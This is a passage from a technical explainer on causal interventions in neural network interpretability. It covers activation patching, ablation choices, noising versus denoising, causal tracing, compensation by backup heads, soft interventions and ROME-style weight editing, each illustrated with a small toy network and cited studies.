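If a linear probe on recorded activations is well trained on plenty of data but does no better than always guessing the most common label, the property is probably not linearly readable at that layer. Later layers are not linear, so they may still be able to use the information, and Elazar and colleagues' claim that the network cannot use it is too strong for a linear probe. For example, a linear probe for "x is odd" that reads only a can only split the values 1, 2 and 3 at a threshold, so it gets at most two of the three inputs right, even though a determines the answer. A linear probe that reads both a and y makes no errors, because it can compute y − 8a, which is −6, −8 and −6 for the three inputs.

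## Fixed-value interventions: setting a component to a chosen value

Recordings can show what information a layer contains, but to find out whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change a value and run the network again. The simplest such change is do(X = x), which replaces the rule for X with the constant x. In the causal graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it. The network then recomputes the variables that depend on X using their original rules, and all other variables stay the same.

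For a given input, the *total effect* of the intervention is the output with X set to x minus the output of the untouched run. It depends on both the value X would have had anyway and the value the researcher chose, so a description of "the effect of this attention head" is incomplete without what replaced the head's output and the prompts used.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, the constant comes from another run of the same network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the components that deal with the landmark, a researcher would take these steps:

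1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and note the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run the base prompt again, but overwrite one component's output, such as that of an MLP layer, with the saved value.
4. Let the later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
5. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from step 2.

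The researcher repeats steps 3 to 5 for every component of interest. If patching a component raises "Paris" relative to "Rome", that component carries information that differs between the two landmarks and that later layers use.

In the toy network, let the base input be 1 and the source input 3:

| Patched variable | a | d | m | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a | 3 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
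| m | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| d | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Patching a reproduces the source run's output of 18, because everything y depends on passes through a. Patching m moves y only part of the way to 18, and patching d leaves y unchanged.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. If the source prompt is about the Colosseum but written in Italian, patching finds the components that track the language. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" would miss a component that only encodes that the answer is a country, because its activation is the same in both runs and overwriting it changes nothing.

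The results also depend on how the output is measured. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the difference between two logits, such as "Rome" minus "Paris", over the probability of the right answer. In one of its experiments, the base run gave the correct name a probability of only 0.03, so a component that works against that name could lower the probability by at most 0.03. An attention head known to suppress the correct name did not show up when the output was measured by probability, but it did with the logit difference.

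Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the idea from mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, if a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the aspirin may account for part of the drug's effect on the disease. In their study of the language model GPT-2, the treatment was changing one word of the prompt. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. When "man" replaced "nurse", it gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%. To find out which components this effect passed through, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt and set one component to the value it has when the prompt contains "man".

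A similar test targeted the attention heads of the smallest standard GPT-2, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. Many of the remaining heads reduced the effect.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

An ablation overwrites a component with a value meant to represent its absence. *Zero ablation* uses zeros, *mean ablation* uses the component's average over a dataset, and *resample ablation* uses its value on some other input. Here is what each does to m in the toy network when the input is 1 and y is normally 2:

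| Ablation of m | m | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Mean over the three inputs | 4 | 4 | +2 |
| Value from input 3 | 6 | 6 | +4 |

On this input, zero ablation would suggest that m raises the output, while mean ablation would suggest that m lowers it. Both measurements are correct, since changing m from 2 to 0 lowers y and changing it from 2 to the mean, 4, raises y. Nothing in the network determines which value counts as "absent". At input 2, mean ablation has no effect because m already equals the mean.

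Researchers usually draw the other input at random and average the results over many draws, which makes resample ablation a random intervention. This average can differ from the result of mean ablation. For a at input 1, the three possible draws give y = 2, 8 and 18, which average 9.3, but setting a to its mean of 2 gives 8. The two differ because y depends on the square of a. Results can also vary widely between draws, as McGrath and colleagues found when they took replacement values from 15 other prompts.

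Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, writes that researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled, except for units whose normal resting value is zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Mean ablation also has problems. Mueller repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, and their mean is the circle's centre, a point that no input produces.

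Real models also show effects with an unexpected sign. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Setting its output to zero could raise the logit of the correct token, even on text where the head had been pushing that logit up. The cause was the normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing the head shortened the stream, so S fell to a smaller number S′ and everything left in the stream counted for more. With D for what the head itself contributes to the logit, the change is

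Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔD

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.15 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head subtracts 0.153, but the rescaling adds 0.2, so the logit rises by 0.047.

Sometimes the choice of value makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a few attention heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every test problem, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value specific to each problem. This agreement is good evidence that the result comes from the heads and not from the choice of value.

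### Two directions, and what each one tests

Suppose a *clean* prompt produces some behaviour and a *corrupted* version of it doesn't. A researcher can test whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour by inserting its corrupted value into the clean run and seeing whether the behaviour breaks. Inserting its clean value into the corrupted run and seeing whether the behaviour returns tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method noising and the second denoising.

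These tests can give opposite answers. Let A and B be two components that are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let C combine them and drive the output:

| Change to A alone | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted value into clean run | C falls to 0 | C stays at 1 |
| Clean value into corrupted run | C stays at 0 | C rises to 1 |

The results for B are the same. Under AND, each component is necessary but neither is sufficient, because restoring one leaves the other corrupted. Under OR, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Anyone who used only noising on the OR network would conclude that neither A nor B matters.

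The same disagreement appears when components vary by degree, as most do, instead of switching on and off. If input 3 is the clean prompt and input 1 the corrupted one in the toy network, y is 18 on the clean run and 2 on the corrupted run. Putting the corrupted m into the clean run lowers y from 18 to 6, a change of 12 out of the 16 points between the two outputs. Putting the clean m into the corrupted run raises y from 2 to 6, a change of only 4 points. So m accounts for 75% of the behaviour by the first test and 25% by the second. The product resembles an AND because a large m has little effect while a is small.

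A component that is sufficient to restore an answer may still depend on earlier components to compute its value. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the pair. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words, but denoising finds only the neuron. Inserting the neuron's clean value is enough to restore the answer because that value was computed from the clean outputs of everything before it.

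The gap also appears in experiments on sets of components. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested sets of attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by zeroing all the other heads. On several languages, a comparison set kept the most accuracy, yet removing that set did much less harm than removing the circuit under study. According to the paper, other heads may duplicate the set's work, or zeroing the other heads may have removed some that were interfering.

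### Causal tracing and the choice of corruption

The best-known denoising experiment is *causal tracing*. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to look for where a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 recalls facts. In the clean run, the model completed a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the words "Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They then repeated the corrupted run while restoring the clean value of the state at one layer and one token.

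Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve the facts and attention then copies them to the end of the prompt.

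Zhang and Nanda repeated this kind of experiment but corrupted the prompt by replacing the subject with a similar one, as in "The Eiffel Tower" and "The Colosseum", instead of adding noise. On 145 pairs of prompts, the peak effect in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. They also tested restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done. Restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the summed effects of the individual layers, and the single-layer peak was fairly weak. The evidence therefore supports a joint role for a group of layers more strongly than a role for any one layer.

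To see why noise behaves differently, Zhang and Nanda studied a task that researchers had already mapped in the smallest GPT-2. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Attention heads called *name movers* attend to the right name and copy it to the output. On ordinary prompts, they gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads shifted their attention to "John". Adding noise to the second "John" instead split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. The noise had disrupted how the heads worked as well as removing information.

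Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement for this reason, though they don't call the results from noise illusory. On some arithmetic problems, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise. Replacement can also fail, depending on which names are corrupted. When they corrupted only the second "John", both methods missed most of the name movers, but when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant found all three.

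### Testing a whole circuit

A *circuit*, in this field, is a set of components that someone proposes as responsible for a behaviour. The usual test of sufficiency is to ablate everything outside the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) writes mean ablation as a do-operation and scores the result as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

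Here m measures the behaviour, averaged over prompts, with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact, and with the whole model intact. A perfect circuit scores 1. The companion test ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact, which should reduce the score to 0.

Researchers who use mean ablation for this know that it is lenient. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) says that its circuits had much more difficulty passing a stricter test, which replaces activations with samples from the training data instead of their mean. It argues that using the mean is an acceptable loss of rigour.

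Benchmarks now compare methods for finding circuits. Patching every component separately is slow, so many methods estimate the effects from gradients. On *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark covering four tasks and five models, these attribution methods did best, along with methods that learn which components to switch off. A later competition based on it, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), scored entries by their faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes. Entrants improved their scores by combining several methods and dropping components whose contributions were unstable.

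A circuit can pass such tests and still reveal little about the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. They set each circuit to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random set with the same number of attention heads and MLP layers. For five of the six tasks, removing the circuit did clearly more damage. But with one attribution method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which seem necessary for almost anything the model does. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

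Circuits of individual neurons were more task-specific. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on it far more than removing another task's neurons, but few of a task's neurons recurred across its examples. The two attribution methods also found different circuits of heads and MLP layers for the same task, sharing only 23% of their combined components. This is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' point that ablating a circuit can show that the behaviour changes on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour could be located only in that circuit.

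### Values the network never produces

With a = 1 and m = 6, the toy network is in a state that no input can produce, although each value occurs separately in some run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose that two neurons' activations always lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, and that (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural states. Patching the first neuron's value from (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patching leads outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

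Replacing words instead of adding noise is only a partial remedy, because it keeps the source and base runs ordinary but the patched run still mixes them. Grant and colleagues measured three common intervention methods and found that the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ among themselves.

An unnatural state may produce the expected answer by an unnatural route. Grant and colleagues built a small example in which four numbers feed three hidden units, and a positive total from those units means "class A". The two class-A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2. The two class-B inputs activate no units, so unit 3 is inactive on all four inputs. They then added the difference between the two classes' average states to each class-B state. Both states now counted as class A, as intended, but for one of them the whole total came from unit 3, which plays no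 part when the network classifies the unmodified inputs.

They confirm the diagnosis by moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of class-A states, after which the network no longer outputs "class A". This supports the diagnosis less than it seems to, because the nearest mixture is the average of the two class-A states, and the example network doesn't assign that average to class A either. The network can respond unnaturally even to an average of natural values, which is another reason to be cautious with mean ablation.

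Grant and colleagues consider a divergence harmless for a claim about the output if later computation ignores it, as the toy network ignores d = 3 when the input is 1. They add that harm depends on the claim, because the same divergence could still mislead someone studying the steps in between. An insertion can also look harmless in every context tested but change the answer in another.

A stronger reply is that answering some questions requires unnatural states. Only a state where a and d differ, which no input produces, can distinguish the toy network from its twin. Such an experiment reveals the rule for y, including how it treats combinations it normally never receives. Whether the network relies on that part of the rule in ordinary use is a separate question, and unit 3 would mislead someone about it.

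Grant and colleagues also tested a training penalty for methods that learn which directions to patch. The penalty keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same intended content. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a light penalty reduced the divergence without making the patches less successful. They acknowledge that the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and that staying close to natural activations doesn't rule out a hidden route.

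### Components that compensate

A second difficulty is that the rest of the network responds to the intervention. In McGrath and colleagues' experiment, the later attention layer made up for part of the loss, and later MLP layers, which had been reducing the answer's logit, reduced it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate for missing parts because of dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

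A toy model by McGrath and colleagues shows how compensation can hide a component completely. Let x equal the input u, and let y = x + f, where f is 0 as long as x equals u and is u otherwise. Normally y is u, and x supplies all of it. Set x to 0 and f supplies u instead, so the measured effect of x is zero. (Here the constant matters again. Setting x to 5 when u is 1 would change y from 1 to 6.)

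Rushing and Nanda looked for compensation on general text by removing one attention head at a time. They measured it as the difference between what the head directly added to the correct token's logit and how much that logit fell when the head was removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found compensation in every model family they tested, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from the normalisation step alone, which rescales whatever remains.

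Some of this apparent repair is probably normal network behavior. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to write a vector that partly cancels what the previous layer wrote. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. Ablating a layer would therefore leave the next layer with less to correct, and its smaller correction would look like repair.

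Heimersheim and Nanda reply that compensation is usually partial, so removing an important component still has a visible, though smaller, effect. For the three name movers, however, the remaining effect is small. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the margin between the right and wrong names by just 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

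Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can be impossible to find in the intact network, because a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and (zero) ablation effect as a component that does nothing. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main components present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. A real backup then ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method depends on removing the right components, which someone must already have found.

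Even when later components compensate, the total effect is the right quantity for predicting what will happen if a component is removed, for example to delete a behaviour from a model. But it is a poor guide to how much the component contributes when the model is intact. To measure that contribution, the researcher has to stop later components from responding, which requires interventions on particular connections.

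### Causes that hide one another

Mueller argues that backup heads are an example of a wider problem with testing components one at a time. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if either throw is removed, so by the test of removing one cause at a time, neither throw broke it. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Backup heads are instead a case of *preemption*, in which one cause prevents the other from acting, as if Suzy's rock had arrived first.

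Preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination, because a researcher can remove the known cause and see what takes its place. With overdetermination, there may be no known cause to start from. Suppose two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. Removing either one makes almost no difference to the third, so a search that tests one neuron at a time would discard both. Testing every combination is impossible even in the smallest GPT-2, whose 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets.

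The neurons in this example form an OR, so denoising would find them but noising doesn't. Mueller accepts Heimersheim and Nanda's remedy of denoising and extends it to cases without a matched pair of prompts, where a researcher can ablate a component when it is active and also inject a high activation when it is not. He also suggests a greedy search, like one Vig and colleagues used, that builds a set by adding the component that most increases the joint effect at each step.

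Mueller argues that missing even a few causes matters, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the search would keep missing the same kinds. But he grants that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same result, their contributions usually add up, so each has its own measurable effect. The evidence for preemption is stronger and includes the backup heads.

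Removing many components at once can hide effects that removing them one at a time would reveal. If one component adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks a model's weight matrices into small parts, therefore treats a single joint ablation as too weak a test. If some parts are unimportant for an input, the output should stay roughly the same when each is scaled by any factor between 0 and 1, in any combination. Since nobody can test every combination, the method tries random ones and also uses gradients to search for the one that most disrupts the output. Finding a disruptive combination refutes the claim that the parts are unimportant, but failing to find one doesn't prove the claim.

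## Soft interventions: giving a component a new rule

Setting m to a constant shows how the toy network responds to that value, but not how it would respond if m depended on a in a different way. To find that out, a researcher replaces the rule m = 2a with another, such as m = a + 1, and leaves everything else unchanged.

A *soft intervention* on a variable X replaces its mechanism with another function, which may still depend on other variables. The fixed-value intervention do(X = x) is the special case in which the new function always returns x. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) also requires the new function to return the same kind of value as the old one and to depend only on variables the old one depended on. The rule m = a + 1 meets both requirements.

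| Input | a | m = 2a | y | m = a + 1 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 4 | 12 |

No constant value of m reproduces the outputs 2, 6 and 12. Fixing m at c gives the outputs c, 2c and 3c, so c would have to be 2, 3 and 4 at once.

On any one input, however, some constant does give the same result. At input 3, do(m = 4) makes y 12, just as the new rule does. This holds for every network without loops. Run the network with the new rule, note the value that X takes, and then set X to that value in the original network. All the other rules are the same in both, so every variable comes out the same. A soft intervention therefore adds something only across inputs, and an experiment on a single input can miss it entirely. At input 1, both rules make m equal to 2. (A transformer layer applies its rule at every token position, so matching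 a new rule on one prompt can take a different constant at each position.)

### Conditional and random rules

Much of the theory of soft interventions comes from the study of policies, which rarely fix a variable at one value for everybody. In *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, Correa and Bareinboim (2020) contrast setting smoking to zero, which means nobody smokes, with a more realistic policy that might reduce smoking among people under 21 by 90%. They distinguish four cases, in which the new rule is the old one unchanged, a constant, a deterministic function of other variables (a *conditional* intervention), or a random draw whose probabilities may depend on other variables (a *stochastic* intervention).

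The smoking policy is stochastic because each young person still smokes with some probability, now a tenth of what it was. Their conditional example is a school where motivated students seek out tutoring. The school then requires tutoring for students with low grades and offers it to nobody else. Tutoring now depends on grades instead of motivation, so the causal graph loses the arrow from motivation to tutoring and gains one from grades to tutoring. Massidda and colleagues' conditions would exclude this policy because it adds an arrow, but Correa and Bareinboim allow it as long as the new graph has no loops.

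A randomised trial is also a stochastic intervention, in which a coin flip replaces whatever normally determines who gets the treatment. Because nothing else influences the assignment, outcomes among the people assigned to treatment x follow the same distribution as under do(x). In the toy network at input 1, drawing m at random from 2, 4 and 6 gives an average y of 4, but y is always 6 in the runs where m is 6, as it is under do(m = 6).

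Correa and Bareinboim's calculus is for predicting a policy's effect from existing data, without trying the policy out. It has three rules for rewriting a probability, each with a condition to check in the causal graph. One rule adds or removes an observed variable. The other two exchange one policy for another, one for when the data include the value of the variable that the policy controls and one for when they don't. If the rewriting ends with every policy replaced by "change nothing", data recorded without any intervention are enough to predict the effect. Since a policy can add arrows to the graph, these exchanges require checking the graphs under both policies. Correa and Bareinboim report that a classic example from 1995 omits this check and reaches a wrong conclusion. A researcher who has a network's weights doesn't need the calculus, because they can install the policy and run the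 network.

### Rules that use the natural value

A rule can also depend on a variable's *natural value*, the value it would have taken without the intervention. Sani, Lee and Shpitser (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects Defined by Shift Interventions*, give as examples increasing financial aid and changing a drug dose. *Long-term memory effects of an incremental blood pressure intervention* considers a hypothetical 15-year programme that lowers blood pressure only in people whose pressure would otherwise exceed a threshold, such as 140 mmHg. In the toy network, the rule "raise m to 4 if it would otherwise be lower" gives m = 4, 4 and 6, so y is 4, 8 and 18.

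When a policy acts repeatedly, the value a variable "would have taken anyway" needs a definition. *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2020) defines the natural value at a given time as the value that would occur if the policy had applied until just before that time and then stopped. A patient's natural blood pressure in year ten therefore reflects nine years of treatment. Similarly, if code caps a neuron in layer 5 and another in layer 10 during a forward pass, the second neuron's natural value already reflects the cap on the first.

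Some policies depend on earlier natural values as well as the current one. *Modified treatment policies that depend on the sequence of natural treatment values* (2026) gives the example of delaying a treatment, which depends on what the patient would have received earlier. The equivalent in a network is a rule in layer 10 that uses the value layer 5 computed, which the code would have to save before overwriting it.

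A natural-value rule is a *transforming intervention*, which modifies the existing mechanism. Steering, for example, adds a vector to an activation. Anyone who knows the old mechanism can also write the result of a natural-value rule as a replacement, which here is m = max(2a, 4).

### "Structural", "parametric" and "soft"

Writers use the terms for these operations inconsistently. Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, call an intervention *structural* if it cuts a variable off from its causes and alone determines the variable's distribution. They call it *parametric* if it changes how the variable depends on its causes but leaves those causes in place. Assigning people an income by lottery is structural, while giving lottery winners $10,000 on top of their usual income is parametric. Other writers use "structural" for any change to the causal graph, including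 a new arrow.

Geiger and colleagues treat "structural" as another name for a fixed-value intervention. That is nearly right, but Eberhardt and Scheines also include random assignment. Here is how their terms apply to five changes to m:

| New rule for m | Type | Eberhardt and Scheines' term | Causes of m within the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fixed-value | Structural | None |
| 2, 4 or 6 at random | Soft (random) | Structural | None |
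| a + 1 | Soft | Parametric | a |
| d + 1 | Soft | Neither | d |
| Natural value + 1 | Transforming | Parametric | a |

Under the graph-based usage, the rules 4 and d + 1 are both structural, because each changes the arrows into m.

The meaning of "soft" also varies. *Computational Identifiability* (2026) counts all four of Correa and Bareinboim's cases as soft, even the one that changes nothing. *SCOUT* (2026), a method for learning causal graphs, uses the word only for interventions that keep the variable's connections to its parents, which is close to "parametric". Readers who see "soft intervention" in a paper therefore have to check whether the variable still depends on its original causes.

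### How many experiments it takes to find the graph

The difference between structural and parametric interventions matters when learning an unknown causal graph. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, study how many experiments it takes to learn the graph of N variables if each experiment randomises some of them. They assume that the variables have no unmeasured common causes, the graph has no loops, the sample has no selection bias, and no effects cancel out. They also assume enough data to know exactly which variables are independent in each experiment.

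Randomising X lets a researcher find what X affects, but it removes the influence of other variables on X. An experiment that randomises both X and Y therefore can't detect a link between them in either direction. To be sure of every link, a researcher needs, for each pair of variables, at least one experiment that randomises exactly one of the two, plus a further test of the pair.

If each experiment randomises one variable, this takes N − 1 experiments in the worst case. If each can randomise any number of variables, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough. For example, 8 variables can be numbered from 0 to 7 in binary. Each of three experiments uses a different binary digit and randomises the variables that have a 1 in that digit. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises exactly one of the pair. A fourth experiment, which changes nothing, shows which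 variables are directly linked.

Parametric interventions can be much faster. Suppose income and health are linked, and a lottery adds $10,000 to some people's incomes. If income affects health, the winners' health will differ from that of the losers. If health affects income, winners will be no healthier on average. But among people with the same total income, the winners will tend to be less healthy, because they earned less before the prize. The lottery therefore reveals the direction of the arrow without removing it, and nothing prevents the researcher from running independent lotteries on many variables at once. Eberhardt and Scheines proved that a single such experiment is enough to recover the entire graph. For 64 variables, the worst-case numbers are:

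| Type of intervention | One variable per experiment | Any number per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 63 | 7 |
| Parametric | 63 | 1 |

If each structural experiment could randomise at most 8 of the 64 variables, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines' formula gives 19.

A more general intervention is therefore no less informative, but the single parametric experiment needs more data because it relies on comparisons within groups that match on many variables. It is also more vulnerable to unmeasured common causes. Randomising income breaks its connection to a hidden cause such as family background, but adding $10,000 to it doesn't. Eberhardt and Scheines give two graphs over three variables that no parametric intervention could distinguish if every pair of variables had a hidden common cause. They conclude that interventions can't be ranked in general as "weaker" or "stronger".

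These counts don't transfer directly to neural networks. The code already specifies which layers feed which, so the graph is unknown only when the variables are concepts that people have proposed. The assumptions also fit poorly, because backup attention heads make effects cancel, and when two variables are exact copies, as a and d are, no test that relies on recordings can show which of them y depends on.

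### Resample ablation as a random rule

Resample ablation gives m a random rule by setting it to the value it takes on a source input, drawn at random for each run. Across many runs, m takes each value as often as it normally does, but its value no longer depends on the current input. Over the three toy inputs, y averages 9.3 normally and 8 when m is resampled, so m's dependence on the input adds 1.3 to the average output.

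When an experiment resamples several components, the researcher also has to decide whether to take their values from the same input. If a and m both come from the same random input, y averages 9.3, because large values of a still go with large values of m. If they come from separate inputs, y averages 8. The two procedures give a and m different joint distributions. Eberhardt and Scheines' counts for structural interventions require separate draws.

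A researcher can also make the draw conditional by replacing m only with values from inputs that share some property with the current one, such as being odd or even. At input 1, m would then be 2 or 6, and at input 2 it would keep its normal value of 4. This tests whether anything about m matters beyond the shared property.

### Weight editing and fine-tuning

Massidda and colleagues give changing a network's weights as their example of an intervention that can't be represented by setting a component to a fixed value. If we change the rule m = 2a to m = 3a, the outputs become 3, 12 and 27, and m still depends on a.

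The best-known editing method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 together with causal tracing. It changes the second matrix W of one MLP layer. If k is the vector that W multiplies, the edit replaces W with W + uvᵀ, so the layer's output becomes

(W + uvᵀ)k = Wk + (v · k)u

The edit adds the vector u in proportion to how closely k matches v. ROME sets v to match the subject of a fact, such as the Space Needle, and u to make the model produce a new answer. For most other text, v · k should be close to zero, so the layer's behaviour should barely change. A successor, MEMIT, inserts many facts at once.

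Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose which layer to edit, assuming that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts known to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. For each fact and layer, they measured how much tracing restored the probability of the right answer, and how much a ROME edit at that layer raised the probability of a new, false answer. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

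Average edit success was above 0.96 on a 0-to-1 scale at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the drop at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other models, editing methods and measures of success, so the high scores are unlikely to fully explain why tracing predicted so little. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer after noise had corrupted the subject. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

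Tracing tests whether an existing value can restore the answer, while editing tests whether some new rule at a layer could change it. An edit can succeed even at a layer that did not store the old answer, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the layer stored the original fact. In the toy network, changing either m = 2a to m = 2.5a or y = a × m to y = 1.25 × a × m makes the output 10 instead of 8 at input 2, but neither change shows where the 8 was stored.

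Work from 2026 mostly supports this separation, with one exception. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up studies confirmed the weak relationship, and proposes using gradients to choose layers instead. Tracing with *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. These few examples aren't a systematic test, but such variation is a problem for any method that edits a single layer.

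The exception comes from *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, although three ways of locating facts agreed. These correlations are across whole layers, while Hase and colleagues compared facts within a layer. So tracing could help to choose which region of a model to edit, even if it is useless for choosing the layer for a given fact.

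Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) selects six neighbouring layers this way, and finds that further training to follow instructions moved the tracing peak in a Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers in a test on Gemma3. The layers chosen by tracing scored less than half a point better on three measures, four points better on a fourth, and worse on a fifth.

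Facts may also be a special case. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules and found that their formulas and verbal descriptions peaked in earlier layers than worked instances, so its method edits several groups of layers. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research concerns facts because facts give researchers a clear target, which leaves open whether other kinds of learning follow the same pattern.

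Fine-tuning, which continues training on new examples, is a soft intervention on many mechanisms at once. Comparing the model before and after shows the joint effect of all the new rules. To attribute a change in behaviour to one layer, a researcher would have to train only that layer or copy its new weights into the original model.

### High-level descriptions under soft interventions

Researchers often want to describe a network with a simpler causal model whose variables stand for groups of neurons. The theory of causal abstraction requires interventions on the network to match interventions on the simpler model. Earlier versions of the theory covered only interventions that set variables to fixed values, and Massidda and colleagues showed that extending them to soft interventions in the obvious way leaves the match ambiguous.

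In their example, a low-level model computes with integers, and the high-level model records only whether each integer is even. A soft intervention then replaces the rule for X₃ with X₃ = X₁ + X₂. Two high-level rules seem to describe this change equally well: "X₃ is even if X₁ and X₂ are both even" and "X₃ is even if X₁ and X₂ are both even or both odd". They disagree only when X₁ and X₂ are both odd, which the low-level rules never produce for any input.

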